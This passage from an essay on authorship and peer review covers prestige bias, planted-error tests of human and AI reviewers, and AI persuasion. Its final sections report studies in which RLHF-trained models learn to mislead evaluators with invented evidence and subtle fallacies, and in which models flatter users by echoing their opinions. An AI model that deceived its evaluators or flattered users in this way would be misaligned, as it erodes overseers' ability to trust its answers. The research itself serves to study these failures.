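Reactions then split. El País removed its article because the philosopher it cited did not exist. Emilio Carelli, the director of L'Espresso, asked whether AI authorship mattered if the book's claims were correct or had at least started an intense debate. He said academics, including some at the French business school HEC, had cited it in scientific articles. According to Lacroix (2025), in *L'IA est un outil d'une puissance extraordinaire pour construire des concepts*, Philosophie magazine had been so astonished by the book's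 origin and reception that it had bought the French rights.

Athenaeum Review (2025) describes the scandal as ironic because people seemed more disturbed by a false author than by the attack on shared facts that the book describes. An Italian journal's review, in the version edited by Mammini and Giaccone in *Recensioni*, presents the book as a work of theory and promises to reveal the truth about it only in the last paragraph, so readers meet the ideas before they learn the source.

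Xun's success is a clear case of uptake, but it was not a blind test, because readers had a false author to defer to, with an invented background in political philosophy and an invented career advising global institutions. Some may have trusted the book because of that biography, and others because it seemed to explain the news. We also hear mainly from people who found the book worth discussing. For every philosopher who praised it, several may have read it and put it aside.

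The disclosure did not work as an experiment either, because it told readers both that AI had been involved and that the publisher had deceived them. Each fact alone could have changed their opinion. El País withdrew its article without judging the theory. A philosopher who had checked the book's argument in February would have had no new reason to doubt it in April, but the published reactions were mostly about who wrote the book.

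It is also uncertain how much of the philosophy came from AI. MOW's *Truffa o genialata?* defends the book, saying that Colamedici wrote a pamphlet and the AI only helped him. *Daoism, Heidegger, and AI* (Filozofia, 2026) instead calls the book the product of an interaction between AI and a group led by Colamedici. If Colamedici had the main idea himself, the book's success shows that readers will take up a philosopher's theory when an AI helps to write it.

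## What author identity does to peer review

According to *The changing forms and expectations of peer review*, the *American Sociological Review* was the first journal to make it a rule to hide authors' names from reviewers. Authors had to put their names on a detachable cover page, and the practice later spread to other social sciences and the humanities.

In *single-blind* review, reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the author doesn't know who reviewed it. In *double-blind* review, neither knows who the other is. Some journals also hide the author's identity from the editor, which is often called *triple-blind* review. This matters because editors choose the reviewers and can reject a paper before any reviewer sees it. An editor who knew that an AI had written a paper on the non-identity problem could send it to sympathetic or sceptical reviewers, and blinding those reviewers wouldn't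 correct for that choice.

Journals in the natural sciences mostly use single-blind review, while humanities journals usually hide authors' names from reviewers, as *Emerging trends in peer review* describes. The best-known experiments on whether authors' names affect reviews come from psychology, medicine, finance, economics and computer science.

### The same paper under different names

In the most notorious of these experiments, *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, Peters and Ceci (1982) took 12 published articles by researchers at prestigious American departments and, with the researchers' permission, resubmitted each to the journal that had published it, under false names and invented, obscure affiliations. According to Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the deception, which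 left nine articles that went through full review. The journals rejected eight of them, often citing serious flaws in method.

Peters and Ceci had no control group, because they didn't resubmit any articles under prestigious names. Many people nevertheless concluded that the original authors' prestige had got the articles published. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If each of the nine articles had faced that same chance of rejection whatever name was on it, the chance of at least eight rejections would have been 44%. The result could mean that reviewers were biased against unknown authors, or only that their verdicts were close to random. Critics also questioned the ethics of deceiving the journals.

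Armstrong (1982), in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions*, responded with an ironic "author's formula" based on his review of research on scientific journals: authors who want quick acceptance should avoid important problems, surprising results and clear writing. If he was right, journals could reject a good paper no matter whose name was on it.

In 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues tested whether reviewers favour prestigious authors. They wrote a fake study about communication during surgery and named two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons as its authors. Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors’ identities* (2016) reports that 62 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal saw these names and 57 did not. Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reports that 87% of the reviewers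 who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not.

The manuscript also contained five deliberate errors. Reviewers found fewer than one on average, whether or not they saw the authors' names. The names made reviewers more favourable but didn't visibly change how well they checked, although so few found errors that a change would have been hard to see. As one reader of Retraction Watch pointed out, the researchers didn't test a version credited to obscure authors. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of prestige from the effect of seeing any name.

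Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested how an author's name affects peer review, using a real finance paper by two members of their team, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002 and had 54,000 citations on Google Scholar. Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university, had 42. In the main comparison, 313 reviewers agreed to review the paper before they saw any author's name. They then received it with only Smith named, only Inoua named, or no author named. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers couldn't look it up.

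| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | 22.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua | 65.4% | 9.9% |

If Smith's name had replaced Inoua's, at least 43 reviewers in 100 would have changed their minds about whether to reject the paper. The researchers doubt that many reviewers knew Smith personally, and since the reviews were anonymous, reviewers couldn't win his favour by praising the paper. They think reviewers assumed that a paper by a famous economist must be good.

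Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation. Of those who replied, 38.5% agreed to review the paper when the name was Smith's and 28.5% when it was Inoua's. Reviewers who agreed after seeing Inoua's name were more lenient than those who first saw it on the manuscript, and the difference between their verdicts and those of fully blind reviewers wasn't statistically significant. Similarly, philosophers who volunteer to judge a paper they know an AI wrote may be friendlier to AI than the rest of the profession, so an organiser should recruit reviewers before revealing that an AI wrote the paper.

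The study used a single paper with an extreme contrast between its authors, so a moderately well-known name probably has a smaller effect. There is also no independent measure of the paper's quality, so we can't say which group of reviewers judged it most accurately.

### Trials on ordinary submissions

Other researchers have compared single-blind and double-blind review on ordinary submissions. The economist Rebecca Blank published the first large trial in 1991. Tomkins and colleagues report that she randomly assigned 1,498 papers submitted to the *American Economic Review* to one system or the other. Authors at the top and bottom institutions did about as well under one system as under the other. Authors at mid-ranked institutions, foreign authors and authors outside universities did better when reviewers could see their names. If reviewers had simply favoured prestige, authors at the top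 institutions should have gained the most.

Tomkins and colleagues ran a trial at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and two who could not. After adjusting for the blind reviewers' ratings, the researchers found that reviewers who saw the names had 1.63 times the odds of recommending a paper if it had a famous author. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from four top technology companies. A reviewer who would otherwise recommend 30% of comparable papers would recommend about 41% of those by famous authors and 47% of those from the companies.

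These figures may overstate the effect of the names. Two blind reviewers of the same paper often disagreed (their quality scores had a correlation of only 0.38), so their ratings were a rough measure of its quality. If famous authors wrote better papers, those ratings would have missed some of the difference. Reviewers who saw the names might have noticed it in the text, and it would then have appeared in the researchers' model as an effect of fame.

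The reviewers who saw authors' names also saw them before bidding for papers to review. They bid for about 20 papers each, compared with 25 for blind reviewers, and favoured papers from top universities and companies. The two groups may have differed in their interest in a paper before they read it. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) shows that this kind of bidding, and a popular way of assigning reviewers, can produce false positives in tests for bias.

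In a newer field experiment, *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated 530 conference submissions with and without author names. Reviewers who saw the names favoured submissions with more senior coauthors. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under the two systems, but the researchers attribute part of that difference to noise, which would also make two blind panels disagree. A comparison of blind and unblinded verdicts on an AI's paper therefore needs a measure of how often two blind panels disagree about the same text.

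The evidence as a whole is mixed. Okike told Retraction Watch that several randomised trials in the 1990s had found no bias in single-blind review. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) describes such biases as highly sensitive to context. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews the published randomised experiments on working peer review systems and says researchers have done little to establish cause and effect. Huber and colleagues show that a name can change a great many verdicts, but we can't tell from their figures how large the effect would be in philosophy.

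Double-blind review also often fails to hide who the authors are. The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024) describes a study in which 60% of reviewers knew or suspected who the authors were, and 90% of those were right. In a randomised trial from 1990, *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review*, blinding worked for 73% of reviewers. The blind reviews averaged 3.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.1 for the others, so hiding the names may have led reviewers to read more carefully.

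Philosophers are used to anonymous review, which may make them better than surgeons at ignoring an author's name. But the blog Absolutely Maybe notes that well-known authors are hard to hide from experts in a small field.

### Is it bias or good use of information?

Tomkins and colleagues point out that reviewers who can see names may use what they know about the authors to judge papers better. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* contains an argument against this. Well-known authors presumably became well known by doing good work, but if that fully explained their success, they would be just as successful when reviewers couldn't see their names.

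An author's record can help a referee who can't always tell how good a paper is by reading it. Suppose she gets a good impression of 70% of good papers and 30% of bad ones, and she is reviewing a paper by a laureate, 80% of whose papers are good. If she relies on her impression alone, she will be right 70% of the time. If she also considers his record, there is still a 63% chance that the paper is good after a bad impression. She should therefore accept every paper he sends, and she will be right 80% of the time. His papers would do worse under double-blind review, even though his reputation reflects only the quality of his work.

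Reviewers may be rational to favour a prestigious author. A finance referee who can't check every step of a model might reasonably trust Smith to have got it right. But Smith's name improved the answers to all six questions that Huber and colleagues asked about the paper, including whether its figures and tables were appropriate. A referee can judge the figures for herself, so it is hard to see why Smith's Nobel prize would matter there. The researchers compare this to the halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing improves people's ratings of everything else. Reasonable trust and the halo effect probably both play some part.

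Judging papers partly by their authors' names can be unfair even when it is sensible. Two equally good papers may get different verdicts because one author has a better record, which makes it harder for the other author to improve theirs. It would also be hard to show that reviewers who know the author's name choose better papers. Citations are a poor measure of quality for this purpose because, as the sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968, famous researchers get more credit for the same work.

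### Schwitzgebel's argument and the replies

In July 2026, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped run the experiment with Dennett's answers, argued that philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI. His post, which Daily Nous quotes at length, is the source of the argument that an expert's authorship is a sign that a text deserves attention. He agrees that a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it. But readers have limited time and can't check everything, especially outside their specialty, so they have to decide what to read, when to look up an author's claims and how far to let the author's framing influence their own thinking. He compares an expert's authorship to publication in a journal, which lets readers know that several experts found the paper worthy.

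Schwitzgebel also thinks that experts choose words better than language models do, often without knowing why one phrase seems right and another wrong. He doesn't think it is enough for an expert to read and approve an AI's draft, because people easily accept an approximate word in a finished sentence when they would have looked for a better one if writing it themselves. He doesn't, however, reject all use of AI in philosophical writing.

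Dale Miller replied that human authorship is useful evidence about an unpublished paper he comes across online. But he said publication in *Ethics* is such strong evidence a paper is worth reading that the author hardly matters any more. A commenter called Grumpy Logician objected that papers vary greatly in quality even in top journals, and that the author's judgement still counts for something after publication because the author has usually thought about the topic far longer than the reviewers have. Miller agreed that he would rather read a philosopher he respects, but he wasn't sure how much it should matter whether a paper was by an AI or by a person whose work he didn't know.

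Grumpy Logician is right that publication doesn't make the author irrelevant, because reviewers miss things. A reader should also know whether the reviewers saw the author's name. If they accepted a paper partly because an expert wrote it, a reader who gives weight to the expert's name counts that name twice. Miller's reply assumes that the journal judged the AI's paper on its merits, but a journal that followed Schwitzgebel's advice would never knowingly judge an AI's paper that way.

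Eli Alshanetsky argued that without a public way to verify who wrote a paper, editors would have to rely on promises and on their own sense of what sounds human.

Matthew Braham asked whether an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would also not be worth reading. Kris Rhodes answered that a correct solution obviously would be worth reading, but for now he doesn't think people should read a paper because a computer claims to have solved the problem. He added that an author's choice of words matters more in philosophy than in a proof.

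Patrick Lin defended ignoring AI-written arguments as a way to save time, since an AI can produce them faster than anyone can reply. Kenny Easwaran passed on an account from someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematics papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. The account is second-hand, but if those proportions are roughly right, a mathematician with limited time has good reason to read a colleague's paper first.

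### Using a verdict to test the source

Schwitzgebel and his critics mostly discuss how a reader should decide what to read and believe. For that, she should use everything she knows, including who wrote the paper. But if other people want to use her verdict to find out whether an AI can do good philosophy, she should ignore the AI's reputation when judging the paper.

The referee with the laureate's paper improves her accuracy from 70% to 80% by accepting everything he writes. But her acceptance, like that of any specialist who defers, gives no new information to an onlooker who already knows the laureate's record, even if she read the whole paper and noticed its faults before deciding to trust him. If she had judged the paper blind, her acceptance would have raised the onlooker's confidence in it from 80% to 90%, and her rejection would have lowered that confidence to 63%.

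A bad reputation can have the same effect. Suppose the referee thinks only 20% of AI papers are good. If one impresses her, she should still think it has only a 37% chance of being good, so she should reject it. She will then reject every AI paper, and an onlooker will learn nothing from her rejections about which ones are bad. Her record will still look respectable, because she will be right 80% of the time if her estimate is correct.

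One solution is to ask for a verdict before revealing the source and another afterwards. Readers can then use the first to test the AI and the second to learn what the philosopher believes, all things considered. At WSDM, the blind reviewers learned the authors' names after submitting their scores, and then discussed the papers. They changed 41 of nearly 1,000 scores, while the reviewers who had known the names all along changed 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that reviewers can keep a blind verdict after learning the source. It doesn't show that the names had no influence on what they believed, because people may stick to a score once they have submitted it.

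We can't tell from the prestige experiments whether an AI's name would affect reviewers more like Smith's or like Inoua's. Reviewers may see an AI as a brilliant mathematician, a source of invented references or both. The AI-label experiments suggest that different reviewers may also react in opposite ways.

Knowing that an AI wrote a paper may also change how people read it. Meme, a commenter on Daily Nous, described giving Claude a half-written paper to see how close its version would come to the one Meme had in mind. Some of the reasoning was hard to follow, and Meme had no confidence that it made sense. Meme then realised that he or she had usually assumed difficult passages by human authors were coherent and worth the effort. Another commenter, Jessie Ewesmont, had noticed the same thing.

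Suspicion of AI-produced work could make a philosopher a better judge, because she would check steps she might have let pass in a colleague's paper. It could also make her give up on a difficult but correct argument. If AI systems earn a reputation for sound reasoning, she may start giving them the same benefit of the doubt she gives her colleagues, and would then be more likely to miss a gap in an argument.

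## Planted errors as a test of whether reviewers check

Researchers can test whether specialists would notice a gap in an argument by adding a known flaw, called a *planted error*, to the text. If specialists approve the flawed text as often as a sound version, their approval is no evidence that they checked the flawed step, even if they read every page.

### What medical reviewers missed

Orthopaedic reviewers in Okike's prestige experiment found, on average, fewer than one of the five planted errors. Earlier trials at other medical journals were larger. In one from 1998, Fiona Godlee and colleagues added eight weaknesses to an accepted paper and sent it to 420 reviewers for a general medical journal. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that the 221 who replied commented on two of the eight on average, and that 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names made no significant difference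 to how many weaknesses reviewers found. But reviewers who saw the names had about twice the odds of recommending rejection, a difference of borderline statistical significance. As in Okike's experiment, the names seem to have affected reviewers' verdicts but not how well they checked.

Also in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues sent 262 reviewers for the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a manuscript with 10 major and 13 minor errors. The 203 who responded found about a third of the major errors, and about 7% recommended acceptance. The finding most relevant to philosophy is that 68% didn't notice that the manuscript's results failed to support its conclusions.

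The largest of these trials, described in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), tested whether training helps. The researchers sent BMJ reviewers three published papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors added. After the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received materials to study at home, and a third received no training. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the trial's 607 reviewers, reports that the reviewers found on average 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

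Training helped a little at first. On the second paper, reviewers who had studied at home found 3.14 major errors and those who had attended the training day found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. About six months later, the gap had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?* concludes with low certainty that training may slightly improve error detection, from 2.7 to 3.25 errors out of nine. That estimate comes from one trial with 418 reviewers, presumably this one, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

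These averages may make reviewers look more careless than they were. As Schroter and colleagues point out, a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper may stop looking, and 76% of the untrained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper. A test with one serious flaw per paper would avoid this problem. The reviewers also knew they were in a study and received no pay, so they may have tried less hard than usual, or harder because someone was watching.

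A more serious problem is that every reviewer in Godlee's and Schroter's trials received a flawed paper. Trained reviewers recommended rejecting the second paper more often than untrained ones (92% after home study and 84% after the training day), but they might also have become harsher towards sound papers. They named more of the planted errors, so the training probably did more than make them stricter. Only a group reading the papers without the errors could have shown how much of the difference came from strictness.

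### Planting errors for AI reviewers

Most of the recent experiments test AI systems as reviewers. Their results matter for a panel of philosophers because a specialist who asks an AI model to check a paper may miss whatever the model misses. Some of the experiments also have better controls than the medical trials.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. If the 11 systems he ranks had missed errors independently, and every error had been equally hard to find, the chance that all of them would miss even one error would have been less than 2%. The systems therefore miss some of the same errors, although the errors they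 find partly differ. Litvak didn't measure how often they objected to something that was correct, and the more successful systems generally made more comments.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested 12 systems, including one they had built, on both the altered papers and clean copies. Their own system caught 71% of the errors in the astrophysics papers, the highest rate for that field, and an OpenAI model with detailed instructions caught 81% in the machine learning papers. Instructions made a large difference. One AI agent caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers only asked for a referee report and 61% when they told it at length what to check.

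The false-positive rates that Zubeldia and colleagues report are shares of objections, not of papers. Their system raised 106 objections to the 15 "clean" astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the AI judges called 2.8% of these objections clearly false. They considered most of the objections either correct or debatable. The clean papers contained no planted errors, but they could still contain the original authors' mistakes.

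In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to damage the reasoning in 133 conference papers, for example by weakening a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. They also made versions of the papers with harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout, because an AI's review can vary even when nothing important has changed. For all 12 AI reviewers they tested, the flaws had no significantly greater effect on the reviews than the harmless changes did. The method was able to detect such an effect, because it found a clear one for an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score.

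The models in that experiment are older than those that Litvak and Zubeldia tested, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also measured different things. A reviewer who spots an error can still give the paper the same score, so someone who sees only the score won't learn about the error. Dycke and Gurevych also cite a 2025 study that used altered papers to examine how human reviewers reason. They report that AI assistance helped those reviewers with steps that require background knowledge.

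*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) plants errors in manuscripts and credits the manuscripts to highly ranked departments or to invented small institutions. The same design could show whether philosophers defer.

Asking people what they think of reviews can't replace such tests. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses at the AI conference AAAI-26, in which people preferred AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The organisers still ran a separate test, using published papers with planted errors, to find out what their AI reviewer caught.

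### Hoaxes and an alleged accident

A hoax is a planted-error test without a control. In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal persuaded the cultural studies journal *Social Text* to publish a parody claiming that physical reality is a social construct. A commenter on Daily Nous points out that only the journal's editorial board, which had no physicists, reviewed the article. Its publication therefore shows that the editors would print physics they couldn't assess, but we can't infer from it what a qualified referee would have said.

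The philosophers Anouk Barberousse and Philippe Huneman revealed another hoax in 2016. They had written a deliberately meaningless article under the invented name "Benedetta Tripodi", and *Badiou Studies*, a journal about the French philosopher Alain Badiou, had published it. This is closer to a test of philosophical refereeing, but nobody submitted a meaningful article of the same style and length for comparison. We therefore can't tell whether the journal's reviewers couldn't distinguish sense from nonsense or let most submissions through.

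The public also hears mainly about hoaxes that succeed, so a published hoax proves that review can fail but not how often it does. Even if every journal in a field rejected 90% of nonsense articles, a hoaxer who tried ten journals would have a 65% chance of at least one acceptance.

Ordinary publishing may sometimes produce a similar case by accident. Gibson (2026), in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, describes a dispute over an August 2025 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* about the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that allows performance-enhancing drugs. In March 2026, Ognjen Arandjelović alleged in the journal *Bioethics* that some of the article's citations were invented and that others didn't support the claims attached to them. He took these as signs of AI involvement and complained that reviewers, editors and readers had apparently all missed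 them.

If he is right, at least some references went unchecked for months. This is weak evidence of whether anyone checked the reasoning, because a referee might test every step of an argument and take its references on trust. Gibson doesn't describe how the journal refereed the article, so the failure to check references may not have been a referee's. In an editorial, Udo Schuklenk of *Bioethics* said that its publisher's automated reference check would have stopped the article before peer review. Such software can detect citations to sources that don't exist, but it is probably worse at detecting when a real philosopher is credited with a view she never held.

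### Checking whether a person did the reading

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) ran a more basic test in 2026, of whether reviewers who were banned from using language models used them anyway. According to a critical blog post, *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, the organisers put hidden marks in the submitted files to identify reviewers who gave them to a language model. They flagged about 800 reviews, checked each by hand to avoid false accusations, and rejected papers by the reviewers concerned. The post gives the number of rejected papers as 500 in one place and 800 in another.

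The organisers wrote that "the thing we must protect most actively is our trust in each other". A reviewer who passes on a model's verdict makes no independent assessment, even if she has never heard of the paper's author. But a review that escapes the check may not be careful either, because the reviewer may have consulted a model in some other way or read the paper herself without thinking much about it. A planted flaw instead tests whether a reviewer finds an error, which she could do with a model's help. To learn whether philosophers have assessed an argument for themselves, an organiser needs to know whether they noticed its flaws and how they found them.

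### Flaws to plant in a philosophy paper

A philosophical version of the test needs flaws that specialists recognise as flaws whatever they think of the conclusion. The table gives four examples for papers on the non-identity problem.

| Flaw | Flawed version | Matched sound version |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | The policy makes "the people of 2200" worse off, meaning whoever lives then. Making people worse off wrongs them, meaning those particular individuals. | Both premises are about whoever lives in 2200. |
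| Invalid step | An act wrongs people *only if* it violates their rights. The policy violates their rights, so it wrongs them. | An act wrongs people *if* it violates their rights. |
| Misreported source | Parfit saw no objection to running down resources, because it is worse for nobody. | Parfit thought the policy open to objection even though it is worse for nobody. |
| Premise denied earlier | The argument assumes that being created can benefit a person, a claim the paper has already rejected. | The earlier passage leaves that question open. |

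"Sound" here means only that the text lacks the planted flaw; its premises may still be false. Both versions in each pair should have the same conclusion, length and style, so that a difference in verdicts reflects the flaw. An organiser could also delete the reply to a well-known objection. Litvak's results suggest that reviewers, at least AI ones, might find this omission harder to notice.

Specialists who won't serve on the panel should first certify each flaw. Working separately, they would read both versions, with the altered passage marked, and say whether the change damages the argument. The passage should be marked because keeping only the flaws they found unaided would make the test easy. They should also look for serious unplanted mistakes in the sound version. Certification is hard even in empirical fields. Three researchers who checked a sample of Dycke and Gurevych's edits judged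 that 90% damaged a paper's soundness, but they agreed only weakly about which ones did. Philosophers may disagree more, because a charitable reader can often repair an equivocation without noticing.

Each panellist should see only one version of a given paper, chosen at random, because comparing the two would reveal the change. The papers should also be unpublished. Some of Schroter's reviewers looked up the papers and found that they came from published articles. They then either assumed that the papers were good or realised that they had been altered and searched harder for errors.

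To test whether specialists check sources, the organiser has to misreport one deliberately and see who looks it up. Zubeldia and colleagues found that an AI agent with access to the cited papers never opened them. It caught 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, compared with 47% for the system that had to read the cited papers. On machine learning papers, having to read the cited papers brought no advantage, perhaps because the models already knew that literature. Philosophers who have read Parfit might likewise catch a misreport of his work from memory, so the organiser should choose a less familiar source.

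### Separating good judgement from strictness

A reviewer who calls every paper flawed will catch every planted flaw. Researchers in signal detection theory therefore distinguish between *sensitivity*, the ability to tell flawed texts from sound ones, and *response bias*, a general readiness or reluctance to call a text flawed.

The usual model assumes that each paper leaves a reader with some degree of suspicion. Flawed papers cause more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap, and each follows a bell curve with the same spread. The reader flags a paper if her suspicion passes some threshold. Let H be the share of flawed papers she flags and F the share of sound papers she flags, which is her false-alarm rate. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then:

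Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and the criterion is how far the reader's threshold lies from the midpoint between them. Suppose a panel flags 45% of flawed papers and 20% of sound ones. Since z(0.45) is about −0.13 and z(0.20) is about −0.84, sensitivity is about 0.72. The criterion is about 0.48, and a positive value means the panel tends to let papers pass.

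A sensitivity of zero would mean that the panel couldn't distinguish flawed papers from sound ones. At 0.72, a typical panellist who compared a flawed and a sound version side by side would pick out the flawed one about 69% of the time. That is better than guessing, but a single reader would still miss most flawed papers.

Another panel might flag 70% of flawed papers and 42% of sound ones. Its sensitivity is almost the same, about 0.73, but its criterion is −0.16, so it is stricter. The more lenient panel is about 1.5 times as likely to approve a sound paper as a flawed one (80% against 55%), while the stricter panel is 1.9 times as likely (58% against 30%). An onlooker therefore needs a panel's approval rates for both sound and flawed papers to decide how much weight to give its approval, even when comparing panels that are equally good at telling the two kinds of paper apart.

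Small tests give imprecise results. If 40 specialists each read a flawed paper and 45% flag it, while another 40 each read a sound paper and 20% flag it, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would run from roughly 0.1 to 1.3. Asking everyone who flags a paper which step fails would also show whether they had found the planted flaw. A philosopher who flags a flawed paper because she dislikes its conclusion hasn't found it, and would probably have flagged the sound version too.

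### False premises that nobody can plant

Philosophers who catch planted slips may still accept a plausible but false premise. An organiser can't easily test for this, because the certifiers would have to agree that the premise is false, and most specialists would then probably reject it too. Before Edmund Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963, a panel might have caught every equivocation in a paper on knowledge and still accepted that knowledge is justified true belief. If specialists share a mistaken assumption about the non-identity problem today, the certifiers probably share it too and will approve a "sound" version that contains it.

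Dycke and Gurevych argue that an AI reviewer that ignores planted flaws will also fail on real papers, whereas one that reacts to them may still do badly outside the test. The same is broadly true of philosophers, who could be good at finding invalid steps but bad at questioning assumptions. If a panel misses most of the invalid steps, an onlooker has good reason to doubt that its members checked the argument. Catching them shows that the members read closely, but the onlooker still has to decide how far to trust their judgement of the premises.

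### Deceiving the reviewers

Planting an error misleads people who give up their time to read the text. Critics of Peters and Ceci objected that they had deceived journals with disguised articles, and a philosopher could reasonably resent spending two days on a paper with a deliberate error in it. Schroter and colleagues instead asked reviewers for consent and told them that the papers were part of a study. In Godlee's trial, one group didn't know it was in a study, but the groups' detection rates didn't differ significantly, so telling reviewers about the study may have little effect on the results.

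An organiser could warn panellists that some papers contain planted flaws, but not say which ones. The panellists would probably read more suspiciously than usual, so their results might overstate how carefully they normally check papers. This is a smaller problem if everyone who judges the AI's paper gets the same warning, since the test then measures how they read when warned.

The organiser should pay the panellists and keep their individual scores private. The organiser should also tell them afterwards what was changed, because a panellist who missed the misreport about Parfit might otherwise repeat it in a lecture.

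## Persuasion without correctness

Source-blinding stops a specialist from deferring to a paper's author, but it doesn't reduce the paper's *persuasive force*, its power to change minds whether or not its conclusion is true. Gallegos and colleagues found that political messages moved opinions by roughly the same amount under every label they tested, so most of the effect must have come from the text.

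### How well AI systems persuade

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four pre-registered experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat with a person or an AI model trying to persuade them, and rated it again. Ordinary online workers raised support by 4.7 points more than a non-political chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters (four of them world champions) by 8.3, and the AI models by about 13.

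The debaters had picked the issues themselves, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but their results didn't improve significantly.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

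The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Across the kinds of persuader, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the partner had made things up.

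These participants were online survey-takers, not experts on the policies. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, versus 7.0 among those who knew less), so expertise may give some protection. A philosophy paper also can't answer a reader's objections as a chat partner can, but it can present more considerations than a specialist has time to examine.

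Among the participants whom the researchers could survey again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An organiser who polls specialists as soon as they finish reading a paper may therefore record a change of mind that won't last.

### Approval without accuracy

Many AI developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and the model is trained to produce more of what they rate highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes. The study's 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage.

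After training on a reward that imitated human judgements of such answers, the model was hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 percentage points more of its answers. On questions it got wrong both before and after training, they approved 41% of its answers before and 65% after. If they approved 80% of correct answers both times, the likelihood ratio for an approval would have fallen from about 2 to 1.2.

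The trained model defended its wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and subtle fallacies. In a separate programming task, it learned to avoid the common errors that evaluators usually check for. This is a problem for tests with planted errors, because a panel might catch the familiar errors an organiser plants but miss the less familiar ones that remain after such training. However, the models were small by today's standards, and a specialist can spend days on a paper.

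Later research has focused on *sycophancy*, the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than others and trusted the sycophantic model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The people who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

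Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared versions of one model given different instructions. The version told to put accuracy before agreement got 81.9% of test questions right after a simulated user pressed it to change its answers, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. But people who discussed policy questions with the more accurate version found it less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy. The study measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, and the accurate version may have sounded blunter, so the result doesn't show that people preferred errors.

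The version with no special instructions also agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on three sets of questions, one of them philosophical. A neutral model would have agreed 50% of the time. If a philosopher mentions her own opinion when she asks a model to check a paper, the model may just repeat that opinion.

Human raters don't always reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human ratings and found that people preferred somewhat more validating answers on average, but this preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

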